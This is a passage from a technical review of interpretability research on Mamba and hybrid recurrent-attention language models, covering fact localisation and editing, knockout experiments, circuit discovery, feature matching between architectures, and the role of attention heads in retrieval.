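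Sen Sharma and colleagues tested which part of the block acts on the subject by restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token while holding one component there at its value from the corrupted run. Up to about block 27, holding the block's whole output weakened the effect of the restoration most, followed by holding the output gate and then the recurrence's output. They conclude that the output projection, W_o, plays a central role in recall.

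Patching gives only weak support for this conclusion. Holding the block's whole output fixed also blocks the contributions of the gate and the recurrence, so it should do the most damage. Sen Sharma and colleagues also subtracted the separate effects of the gate and the recurrence from the effect of the whole block, and attributed what remained at the subject's last token to W_o. But the block multiplies the gate and the recurrence, so their separate effects don't sum to their joint effect. Suppose the recurrence gives 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and the gate gives 0.2 and 0.5. The corrupted product is 0.2. Restoring the recurrence adds 0.4, restoring the gate adds 0.3, and restoring both adds 1.3. The remaining 0.6 comes from the multiplication, which happens before W_o is applied.

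### Rank-one editing without an MLP

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a single fact by changing one weight matrix. For example, it can make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk = v. In a transformer, W is the second matrix of an MLP.

1. It runs the prompt and records the input to W at the subject's last token. This is the key, k*.
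2. It uses gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model answer "England", while limiting changes to unrelated answers.
3. It adds a rank-one matrix to W so that the key k* now returns v*:

W_new = W + (v* − W k*) uᵀ / (uᵀ k*),  u = C⁻¹ k*

Here C is the average of k kᵀ over ordinary text, unrelated to the C of the recurrence. If C were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, the value for a key at right angles to k* would stay the same, and the value for a key with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to k* would receive 60% of the change. The real C reduces the change along directions that many ordinary keys share.

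Mamba has no MLP, so Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to each of the block's three large projections in turn, in every layer. For W_a, which feeds the convolution and recurrence, and W_g, which feeds the output gate, the key is the block's input at the subject's last token. For W_o, it is the recurrence's output after gating. They made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset that gives each prompt a true answer and a false one to insert, and computed three scores:

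- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Generalisation applies the same test to paraphrases of the prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still prefers the correct answer.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it sharply. Sen Sharma and colleagues plot the scores across layers.

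| Edited projection | Where editing works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| W_a | Early to middle layers, with a high overall score | Poor generalisation in the earliest layers |
| W_g | Early to middle layers, including good generalisation in early ones | Sudden drops in efficacy and generalisation at some middle layers; decline after about layer 43 |
| W_o | Early to middle layers, with the best overall score and generalisation, and competitive specificity | Decline after about layer 43 |

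On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues describe W_g as unpredictable after layer 30, so W_o is the safest choice of the three. The decline after layer 43 may occur because editing W_g or W_o changes the residual vector at the subject's last token, and later blocks must still carry that change to the end of the prompt. According to their ablations below, much of this transfer happens in layers 43 to 48, so an edit in a later layer would come too late.

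The efficacy score is lenient. An edit that gives "England" a probability of 2% and "France" 1% counts as a success, even if the model would output something else.

### Linear relation decoding

Patching and editing show where information about the subject matters, but not how the model turns it into an answer. Hernandez and colleagues had found that in transformers a single linear map can often approximate this step for a given relation. If s is the enriched vector at the subject's last token and F is everything the model computes from it, then

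F(s) ≈ β J s + b

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how the output changes when s changes slightly, and β is a scaling factor. Hernandez and colleagues average J and the offset b over a few examples. For the relation between a country and its capital, the same J and b should turn the vector for France into one for Paris and the vector for Japan into one for Tokyo.

Sen Sharma and colleagues estimated these maps from five examples per relation and used a grid search to choose the layer, the scaling factor and the rank of J. The maps gave the right object for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba-2.8B and 11 of 26 in Pythia-2.8B. In both models, they failed for relations with many possible answers.

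The similar counts suggest that the two models decode facts in ways of similar complexity. But relations with few possible answers are easier to guess, so a score above 50% means less for them. For relations that don't score above 50%, the model may use a nonlinear computation, or five examples may be too few to estimate the map.

### Cutting one link in a recurrence

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another, to find the order of the steps in transformers' factual recall. Blocking the final position's attention to the subject in middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35% to 45%.

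Mamba has no stored link between tokens to mask, so a researcher subtracts the token's contribution, as given by the hidden attention matrix. In the three-token example, subtracting token 1's contribution from output 3 lowers that output from 1.703 to 1.037. Output 2 stays at 1.910, and the recurrent state doesn't change, so token 1 can still affect later outputs. Setting token 1's input to zero while keeping the gates the same also lowers output 3 to 1.037, but it lowers output 2 from 1.910 to 0.1 as well.

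Without a softmax, the other weights don't rise to compensate for the cut, so the output usually changes size. The prediction may then change because of the unfamiliar size as well as the missing information.

The short convolution also carries information past the cut. In "Beats Music is owned by", if each word is one token, it mixes some of "Music" into the recurrence's input at "by". Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore blocked a token's influence on all later positions instead.

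They ran this coarser version on 700 facts, blocking ten layers at a time:

- Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%, in early to middle layers. These tokens express the relation.
- Blocking the whole subject did the most damage in two separate ranges of layers. In the earliest layers, the model probably has to combine the subject's tokens into one name. In layers 43 to 48, it passes information about the subject to later tokens.
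- Blocking only the subject's last token did damage around layers 20 and 21, where Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model needs the complete name to look up facts about it.

### Which links to the final token matter

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) return to cutting individual links by setting entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero. They argue that, despite the leakage, this simple method reproduces the main pattern known from transformers. A drop in the answer's probability shows that the cut affected something the model depends on, but if the probability doesn't change, the information may have taken another route.

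The experiments covered Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with 130 million to about 2.8 billion parameters, Falcon-Mamba-7B, and GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral transformers. The main comparison used 672 facts from CounterFact that all the models being compared answered correctly. Each run cut the links from one group of tokens to the final token in nine consecutive layers.

| Links cut, from | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | Transformers |
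|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers |
| The relation | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise | In GPT-2, a large drop in early layers that fades with depth |
| The first token | Little effect | Little effect | Clear drop in nearly all models |
| The final token itself | Drop in late layers, then a rise to almost 1 | Little effect | Little effect |

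The result for the subject's route is the most consistent. The route peaks at about 70% of the depth, or around block 45 in a 64-block model. This is within the range of blocks 43 to 48 that Sen Sharma and colleagues found with a different intervention.

In Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the relation matters in early to middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found that it matters in later ones. But Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the relation's tokens from influencing any later position, including those of other relation tokens, whereas Endy and colleagues cut only those tokens' links to the final token. The relation's tokens could first exchange information among themselves and then pass it to the final token in later layers, which would produce both results.

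When Endy and colleagues cut the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1 for almost every fact, however low it had been before. The effect comes mainly from the last layer, but they did not determine the cause.

The last layer may normally reduce the model's confidence, so that removing part of its output makes the model almost certain of whatever it already ranked first. Endy and colleagues selected facts that the model answers correctly, so its first choice was always the right answer. Repeating the test on facts that the model gets wrong would show whether the removal improves recall or only raises confidence.

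Window size also affects these results. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest Mamba but only 14% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, and the cuts impaired the smallest models much more. With smaller windows, the smallest models behaved more like the larger ones. In general, larger windows gave stronger but less precise effects, but the subject's route stayed in the same place.

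### Feature knockout

Endy and colleagues also asked which parts of the recurrence carry information about the subject to the final token. Their feature knockout cuts the same links in only some of the channels. They call channels "features", a different meaning from the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder. They use A to calculate how much of the past each channel in a layer would keep at a fixed gate, and sort the channels by that amount. They call the third with the slowest decay context-dependent and the third with the fastest decay context-independent.

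Endy and colleagues found that in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the subject's links in the slow third of channels had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fast third had little or no effect. For links from the relation, the first token and the final token, cutting the slow third and cutting the fast third had similar effects.

Part of the result follows from the recurrence. With a gate of 0.1 at each of ten tokens, a slot with A = −0.1 keeps 90% of its content and a slot with A = −10 keeps 0.005%. By the end of the prompt, the fast slot contains almost nothing from the subject to remove. The experiment is still informative because a model could have used very small gates to keep the subject in a fast slot. With gates of 0.001, the slot with A = −10 also keeps 90%. The trained models don't seem to rely on this for the subject.

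Endy and colleagues suggest pruning the fast channels to make models smaller. Their experiment supports this weakly, because it cuts only one kind of link on one kind of task. Fast channels may be important for processing nearby words, and in factual recall the relation's links through fast channels matter about as much as its links through slow ones.

### What localisation tells an editor

In transformers, the layer where tracing locates a fact turned out to be a poor guide to where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each of them at several layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved, which is stricter than checking whether the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing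 effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also measured how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict an edit's success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But they also tried other kinds of edits, including erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

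Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some of them do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a model stores the behaviour at that location.

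Other researchers report that more precise localisation does help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers. Its edits disturbed unrelated facts less than edits made by methods based on causal tracing, but they somewhat reduced fluency. *SCAN* (2026) also selects small components, and it did better than other methods on almost all measures after 1,000 consecutive edits. In the two transformers it examined, about half of the important components were at the last token, and they were concentrated in shallow layers and in middle-to-deep ones.

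These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for editing a particular fact. Finer selection may matter more for limiting side effects than for inserting the new answer. The newer methods differ from ROME in other ways besides how they locate facts, so better localisation may not explain all of the improvement.

Mamba shows a similar gap between tracing and editing results. Restoring the output gate had a very weak effect on recall, yet Sen Sharma and colleagues could insert facts by editing the gate's weights, W_g, in many layers. So their successful edits to W_o don't show that Mamba stores its facts there. They also compared averages across layers, but testing whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit would require comparing tracing and editing results for each fact, as Hase and colleagues did.

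Tracing is more useful for choosing the token and the latest workable layer. Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as tracing suggests. In Mamba-2.8B, tracing also supports editing at that token, before the subject's information moves to later tokens around layer 43.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that any model that reads from left to right will recall facts at the subject's last token, because it cannot recognise the whole name before then. The Qwen results are compatible with this, since they concern which part of the layer recalls the fact at that token.

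Like a steering vector, an edit to W_a or W_o can change the selection gates, and therefore how well the model retains information from the rest of a text. The standard scores would miss this side effect because CounterFact's prompts are mostly a single sentence. To detect it, researchers would have to place the edited subject in a long document and ask the model about something else in it.

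## Task circuits and sparse features

ROME changes a fact by editing a single matrix, but most tasks require several model components to work together. A circuit is a set of components, and links between them, that is sufficient to produce a particular behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this definition. Researchers test how faithful a proposed circuit is by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

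A faithful circuit may be little more than a list of components, without an explanation of the algorithm they implement. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats finding the algorithm as a further step, after testing whether a model encodes a property and whether a component causes a behaviour. There may also be more than one faithful circuit. For example, Jiang and Zhang's search through Mamba-2's gates found one important group of heads but missed another.

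### Nodes and links in Mamba

Because the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs, a researcher can treat layers as nodes and cut the link from layer i to layer j by changing only what layer j receives:

patched input_j = input_j − output_i + corrupted output_i

All other layers still receive the original output of layer i. A 48-layer Mamba has 1,225 such links, counting the embedding and the final output as two extra nodes.

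These links connect layers at the same token, so they leave out the short convolution and the recurrent state, which carry information between tokens within a node. A node is also harder to divide than in a transformer, because a Mamba-1 layer has thousands of channels instead of a few attention heads.

Phylliida's *Mamba Lens*, a software library for such experiments, lets researchers change more than 20 quantities in each layer, including the recurrent state after every token. Replacing the state after token 10 replaces everything the layer has stored from the text up to that point. To isolate what one token contributes, a researcher has to patch that token's input to the convolution or to the recurrence.

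### Indirect object identification

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a circuit in Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47. One of their prompts is "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ...", and the model should continue with "Lucas", the only name not repeated. Mamba-370M does so on about 96% of the prompts they built from four templates.

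They corrupted each prompt by changing a name so that the right answer also changed. Their main measure is the normalised logit difference, which compares the scores of the original and the new answer. If "Lucas" leads "Emma" by 4 in the original run, trails by 4 in the corrupted run and leads by 3 after a patch, the result is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.875. A value of 1 means the model behaves as it did on the original prompt, and 0 means it behaves as it did on the corrupted one.

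Replacing a layer's input at a single token had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. Setting a layer's whole output to zero also did the most damage there. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy, and they found the same in the transformer GPT-2 Small.

A third experiment tested which layers need to move information between tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed corrupted inputs to the convolutions of all layers, which also corrupts the recurrences that follow. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 was also in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it probably matters mainly for processing each token separately. The method removes only information that differs between the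 original and corrupted prompts, so layers may still move shared information between tokens.

### How layer 39 handles the names

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared each token's write with later recurrent states in layer 39 and found that the most persistent writes came from the token after each name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution had moved the names forward. To find out which, they patched each of the convolution's filter positions separately. The filter position that takes its input from the previous token had the largest effect, which means that layer 39 itself shifts the names forward by one token.

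The convolution in this model covers only three tokens in practice. The weights for the fourth token, three positions back, are always zero. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso think this is probably due to a bug in Mamba's training code.

They next tested whether they could swap one name for another by addition. For each name and each of the five places where a name occurs, they averaged the recurrence's input at the following token over 50 to 100 prompts. They then subtracted the current name's average and added a different name's. The model preferred the intended answer more than 95% of the time.

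The averages for the first three places were interchangeable, so the average for "Lucas" as the second name could replace the average for "Lucas" as the first. They were much less compatible with the averages for the fourth and fifth places, where names are repeated. The model therefore seems to represent a repeated name differently from a new one.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's intervention on the input to layer 39's recurrence shows that names behave like directions that one can add and subtract in that input. They conclude that the recurrence stores names linearly, but the resulting change in the state need not be linear. Mamba-1 also computes Δ, B and C from this input, so the intervention changes them too, and the write to the state multiplies the input by Δ and B.

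Patching the state at different tokens showed that layer 39 carries the names from the token after each name to the end of the prompt. Patching the layer's output affected the answer only when done at the last token. The layer therefore collects information about the names and passes it on at the token where the model makes its prediction.

### Positional edge attribution patching

Testing each link between layers in a separate run is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all links at once from gradients:

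score of link i → j = (corrupted output_i − output_i) · gradient_j

Here gradient_j describes how the performance metric responds to small changes in layer j's input. If patching changes that input by (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient is (3, 2), the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The true effect may not be linear, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso average the gradient over several partial patches.

Ordinary EAP sums a link's scores over all tokens, so a link that scored +0.5 at one name and −0.5 at another would appear useless. Positional EAP keeps a separate score for each token. A search then looks for the smallest set of top-scoring links that reaches a chosen accuracy.

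The resulting circuit has an accuracy of 85.2%, which mostly reflects the search's target of 85%, and a normalised logit difference of 0.877. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not report the number of links, but the connections they list for the embedding, layer 0 and layer 39 add up to more than 500. A 20-token prompt has 24,500 possible links, so this is a small share of the graph but far too many to explain one by one. Nearly every earlier layer feeds into layer 39 at each of the five names.

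Removing all of layer 39's outgoing links except those at the last token lowers accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. This agrees with the patching results and suggests that some links in the circuit contribute very little.

They also ran a separate search without token positions, looking inside the layers with ACDC, a slower method that tests links one at a time. The circuit it found reached 88% accuracy on new prompts and again included the shift in layer 39.

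Much of the computation remains unexplained, including what layer 15 does, how the layers after layer 39 turn its output into a name, why names move forward by one position, and how the model identifies the missing name. Earlier researchers described an algorithm in GPT-2 Small that finds all the names, discards those that occur twice and outputs the remaining one. A recurrent state could do something similar by adding a name at its first mention and subtracting it at its second, leaving only "Lucas". The incompatible averages for new and repeated names would fit this explanation, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not test it.

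They argue that an earlier layer must mark repeated names, because layer 39's convolution cannot distinguish the third name from the fifth. But it may be able to, because it also covers the next word, which is "went" after the third name and "gave" after the fifth. Layer 15's presence in every minimal set is better evidence that an earlier layer moves relevant information.

### Induction and the off-by-one pattern

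In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found the same shift in a different task, induction, which they studied in Mamba-130M using sequences of the form A B ... A. They used path patching, which replaces an activation and lets the change spread only along selected routes. Here, they prevented the change from entering other layers' recurrent states.

Replacing the state just before the second A had by far the largest effect in layer 17. The table shows the results of tracing the information back through that layer. Its ranges cover distances of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As, with 128 random sequences per condition.

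| Patched in layer 17 | Token that differs in the corrupted run | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Recurrence's input at B | B | About 0 |
| Recurrence's input at the token after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Convolution's input at B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Convolution's input at the first A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The convolution therefore brings A and B together at the token after B, and the recurrence stores them there. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern. The model could have stored the pair at B itself, and they don't know why it doesn't. In an early look at indirect object identification in Mamba-130M, they also found that names enter the state one token late.

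Most of Arora and colleagues' small models likewise linked a pair one token after its value, and convolution ablations in those models support the filter's role. This agreement with the pretrained models makes it more likely that the shift is a common solution in Mamba-1, but it doesn't show that every layer or task uses it.

The induction circuit is also less complete than it may appear from the table. Wang and colleagues describe the layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant, but at distances of 64 and 128 tokens, patching layer 12 lowered B's logit by about 2, more than patching layer 20 did. Their design blocks earlier layers from changing what layer 17 stores, so it would miss any layer that works that way.

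They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. But Mamba-130M, like Arora and colleagues' small models, does both steps in one block, and it stores the pair in a merged state. The algorithms match only if one ignores these differences, which affect how each model fails.

### Matching features between models

Wang and colleagues also compared what the two architectures represent. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features each on the residual stream after every layer of Mamba-130M (24 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers). The two models have the same tokeniser, training data and residual width (768).

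They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded when each feature was active and how strongly. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one with the most similar activity:

match_i = max over j of correlation(Pythia feature i, Mamba feature j)

A match of 1 means the two features rise and fall in proportion. The average match was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. Matching features tended to lie at similar relative depths, so layer 4 of Pythia corresponded roughly to layer 8 of Mamba.

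An average of 0.74 is difficult to interpret without controls, so Wang and colleagues repeated the search in two other settings.

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Retraining the SAEs on the same model lowered the average correlation to 0.81. Training a new Pythia lowered it by a further 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.02. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched about as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia, but individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the architectures. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

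With these controls, the result is good evidence that many residual-stream features occur in both architectures. However, the 0.02 gap may be slightly too small, because the search in Mamba covers 24 SAEs while a Pythia model has only 12, and searching more candidates makes a high maximum more likely.

Features with correlations near 1 are usually simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a bracket or a word ending. Two models with the same tokeniser could easily share such features, since the token's identity is already in the embedding. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how complex each feature was, and more complex features had lower correlations in both the Mamba comparison and the comparison with a second Pythia. An untrained Mamba, used as a control, would have shown how much of the agreement comes from the input tokens alone.

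Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026). They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature. They measured alignment by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

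The highest similarity for any feature was only 0.41. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens would have to share about 58 of them to reach that score. Nagaraj and colleagues counted anything above 0.35 as strong alignment, a threshold they chose after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. They acknowledge that they have no chance level for comparison, and a reader cannot tell whether 0.35 is high without knowing how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would have a similarity of 0.38 by chance, while two active on 1% would have a similarity of only 0.005.

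The same problem affects their account of the three features that fell below the threshold. One responds to headings at the end of Wikipedia articles and another to slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that such features reset Mamba's state, but they did not change the features or measure the state. Another feature mixes web addresses, hyphens and foreign names, while its closest Pythia counterpart responds only to times in tables. They hypothesize that Mamba's limited memory causes the mixture, but acknowledge that the Mamba SAE may have had too few features to separate these cases, since its dictionary has 12,288 features and the Pythia dictionary has 32,768.

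### From similar features to similar mechanisms

A high correlation shows that two features are active on the same tokens, but not how the models compute them or what they use them for. For example, a transformer could use an attention head to compute a feature that is active whenever the previous token is a digit, and Mamba could use its convolution. The two features would still have a correlation of 1.

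Matched features could also differ in their effects. One model might use the feature to continue a number, while the other might hardly use it. Researchers could test this by removing both features and comparing how the predictions change. Wang and colleagues matched features only by their activity and don't report such a test. Their evidence for similar mechanisms comes from the separate study of induction. They describe that study as qualitative and report patching results only for Mamba.

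Mohan and colleagues found similar activity but different function in Mamba and GPT-2 using an SAE that compressed 768 numbers into 230. Wang and colleagues expand 768 numbers into 24,576, so the units in the two studies are hardly comparable.

SAEs for state writes could cover what the residual stream leaves out, but their features are still unstable across training runs.

The results justify trying the same feature-based methods on both architectures, but not assuming that a circuit found in a transformer also exists in Mamba.

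### Transcoders for Mamba blocks

An SAE breaks a vector into features but does not show how a layer produces one feature from others. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer that imitates part of a model, with only a few of its features active at a time. It takes the original part's input x and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of one feature to another in a later layer is

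z_j (d_j · e_i)

where z_j is the earlier feature's activation, d_j its decoder direction and e_i the later feature's encoder direction. If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the earlier feature contributes 0.6.

In transformers, researchers usually train transcoders to imitate the MLP. Because Mamba-1 has no separate MLP, the blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* (2026) introduces MambaCoders, which imitate an entire Mamba block.

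A block's output depends on earlier tokens, but a MambaCoder receives only the current token's residual vector. In the first layer, that vector is just the token's embedding, so a MambaCoder cannot reproduce anything the block retrieves from the context. In later layers, it can use context that earlier blocks have added to the vector. The post's author considers the problem minor because most movement of information between tokens happens before the last layer, but does not report how accurately the MambaCoders reproduce the blocks.

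To trace a feature back to earlier tokens, the author uses the hidden attention weights. The contribution of channel c at token s to a later feature at token t is

α_ts · x_s · (W_oᵀ e_i)_c

Here α_ts is the channel's hidden attention weight, x_s is its input at token s, and the last factor measures how strongly the channel's output activates the feature. The post's formula omits W_o, but without it the dimensions of the channels and the encoder direction don't match.

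The method treats the convolution and the output gate as scaling factors, each equal to the value after the operation divided by the value before it. This is reasonable for the gate, which acts on each channel at a single token, but for the convolution it can identify the wrong token. Suppose a channel's value is 0.1 before the convolution and 0.6 after it, with 0.5 of the result coming from the previous token. The method multiplies the current token's value by 6 and attributes all 0.6 to that token. The off-by-one pattern is this kind of case. The author calls the step a brute approximation that holds when most of the mixing between tokens happens in the recurrence.

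### The "hunger" circuit

The MambaCoders post describes a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Given "I'm so", the model predicted words such as "excited" and "happy". When the prompt mentioned eating toast for breakfast before "I'm so", the top prediction changed to "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 became strongly active at the last token. The feature's decoder direction is close to the embeddings of words such as "food", "bowl" and "delicious".

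Tracing revealed one main route to this feature. It starts at the embedding of "eat", passes through channel 920 of layer 0's recurrence, and ends at feature 3498 at the last token. In layer 1, the feature helps predict "hungry".

The author tested whether the feature affects the prediction by activating it artificially on the prompt "I'm so", which changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". Activating it after "Once upon a time" produced stories about dinner, baking and kitchens in the four examples shown.

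These interventions show that the feature can push the model towards words about food. They don't show that the model needs it to predict "hungry" after the sentence about breakfast, because the author did not switch it off there. The feature's activation plausibly comes from "eat" through channel 920, but the only evidence for this route is the attribution formula. Silencing that channel's contribution from "eat" would test the route directly. The other words about food in the prompt, "toasts" and "breakfast", could also contribute.

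### Modular addition

*A short project on Mamba* reports about 20 hours of work on how a mechanism develops during training. Its author trained a heavily simplified Mamba to decide whether the sum of two numbers was divisible by a large prime. The model memorised its training examples and only later learned to generalise, a delay known as grokking that researchers had studied closely in transformers on similar tasks. As this happened, gate activations became more alike across examples and showed somewhat different patterns for odd and even sums. The author did not intervene on these patterns, so they suggest where to look for an algorithm without identifying one.

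### The scale of circuit research

The Mamba studies are small compared with recent work on transformers. They cover one task in a 370-million-parameter model, mainly one task in a 130-million-parameter model, and one feature in a four-layer model. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced circuits for many behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial transformer language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

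Researchers have also begun to automate the search for circuits across tasks. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove links from a transformer while preserving the behaviour under study. The agent found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and could also find circuits for behaviours outside its training set without a new search.

Some of these search methods should transfer to Mamba fairly easily, since EAP needed only small changes to work there. Explaining the circuits they find is harder in either architecture, and the 2025 review still describes circuit discovery as labour-intensive. In Mamba, a search over layers also doesn't show how information moves between tokens, because that happens inside each node. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso needed separate experiments on the convolution, the recurrence's input and the state to explain only part of what happens in layer 39.

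## How attention and recurrent layers divide retrieval in hybrid models

Most of the circuits described so far come from small models whose only long-range memory is a recurrent state. Many recent large models are hybrids, which combine recurrent and attention layers. This saves memory, because a model with attention in one layer out of four needs only about a quarter of a comparable transformer's KV cache. The attention layers compensate for the weak retrieval of pure Mamba models.

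| Model family | Recurrent layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet | One layer after every three recurrent layers |
| Granite-4.0-H (IBM) | Mamba-2 | Four of 40 layers in the 1B and 7B models |
| Nemotron-H (Nvidia) | Mamba-2 | Four layers alongside 24 recurrent ones in the 4B model |
| Falcon-H1 (TII) | Mamba | In every layer, in parallel with the recurrence |
| Jamba (AI21) | Mamba | One layer in eight |
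| RecurrentGemma (Google) | A simpler recurrence that updates a vector element by element | One layer in three, limited to the last 2,048 tokens |

Information that a hybrid model retrieves from its context could have come through the attention cache or the recurrent state. Some researchers test which one the model used by removing components, and others by transplanting activations between prompts. The two methods have led to quite different descriptions of what the recurrent layers do.

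### Gather-and-aggregate heads

In transformers, retrieval depends on a small number of attention heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, build on two types they had identified a year earlier, gather heads and aggregate heads. Their example is a list of entries such as "scallops:50", one per line. A gather head copies information about both "scallops" and "50" into the residual vector at the line break after the entry. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head attends to the line breaks, finds the one whose entry matches the question and copies out its value.

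The two heads divide the task as in induction. In Mamba, the off-by-one pattern would also put the pair at the line break.

Bick and colleagues used these heads to decide how much attention a hybrid needs. They zeroed the output of each of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time, and measured the drop in accuracy on a synthetic retrieval task. They then kept the most important heads, replaced the rest with a variant of Mamba-2, and trained the hybrid to imitate the original model.

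| Attention heads kept | Accuracy on synthetic retrieval | Retrieval-heavy benchmarks, relative to the original | Knowledge benchmarks, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 49.2% | 101.4% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 88.3% | 100.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 101.3% |
| 512 | 99.4% | 98.2% | 103.0% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, recover nearly all of the lost retrieval performance, while scores on the knowledge benchmarks hardly depend on attention. With these heads, Bick and colleagues could also shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss in performance. They infer that pure recurrent models need large states partly to make up for missing retrieval heads.

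The recurrent parts of this hybrid could adapt to the ten heads during training. The experiment therefore shows how little attention a hybrid can manage with, but not how a hybrid trained from scratch divides retrieval between its attention and recurrent layers.

### Switching off attention

Michalak and Abreu (2025) make the strongest claim about this division in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, where they write that retrieval "depends exclusively on self-attention layers". They tested whether Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma could find one sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. In each attention layer, they kept the k heads whose attention was most concentrated on a few tokens and set the outputs of the rest to zero.

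With no heads left, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the context and question in the prompt, a technique meant to help recurrent models retrieve, didn't help.

Michalak and Abreu also report near-perfect retrieval with 15% of the heads, or 5 of the 32 heads in each of Jamba's attention layers. But according to their results section, Jamba's accuracy declined gradually below 27 heads and fell sharply to zero at 6. In their discussion, they put the tipping point at 4. The 15% figure is therefore doubtful, although Bick and colleagues' results make it plausible that a few well-chosen heads are enough.

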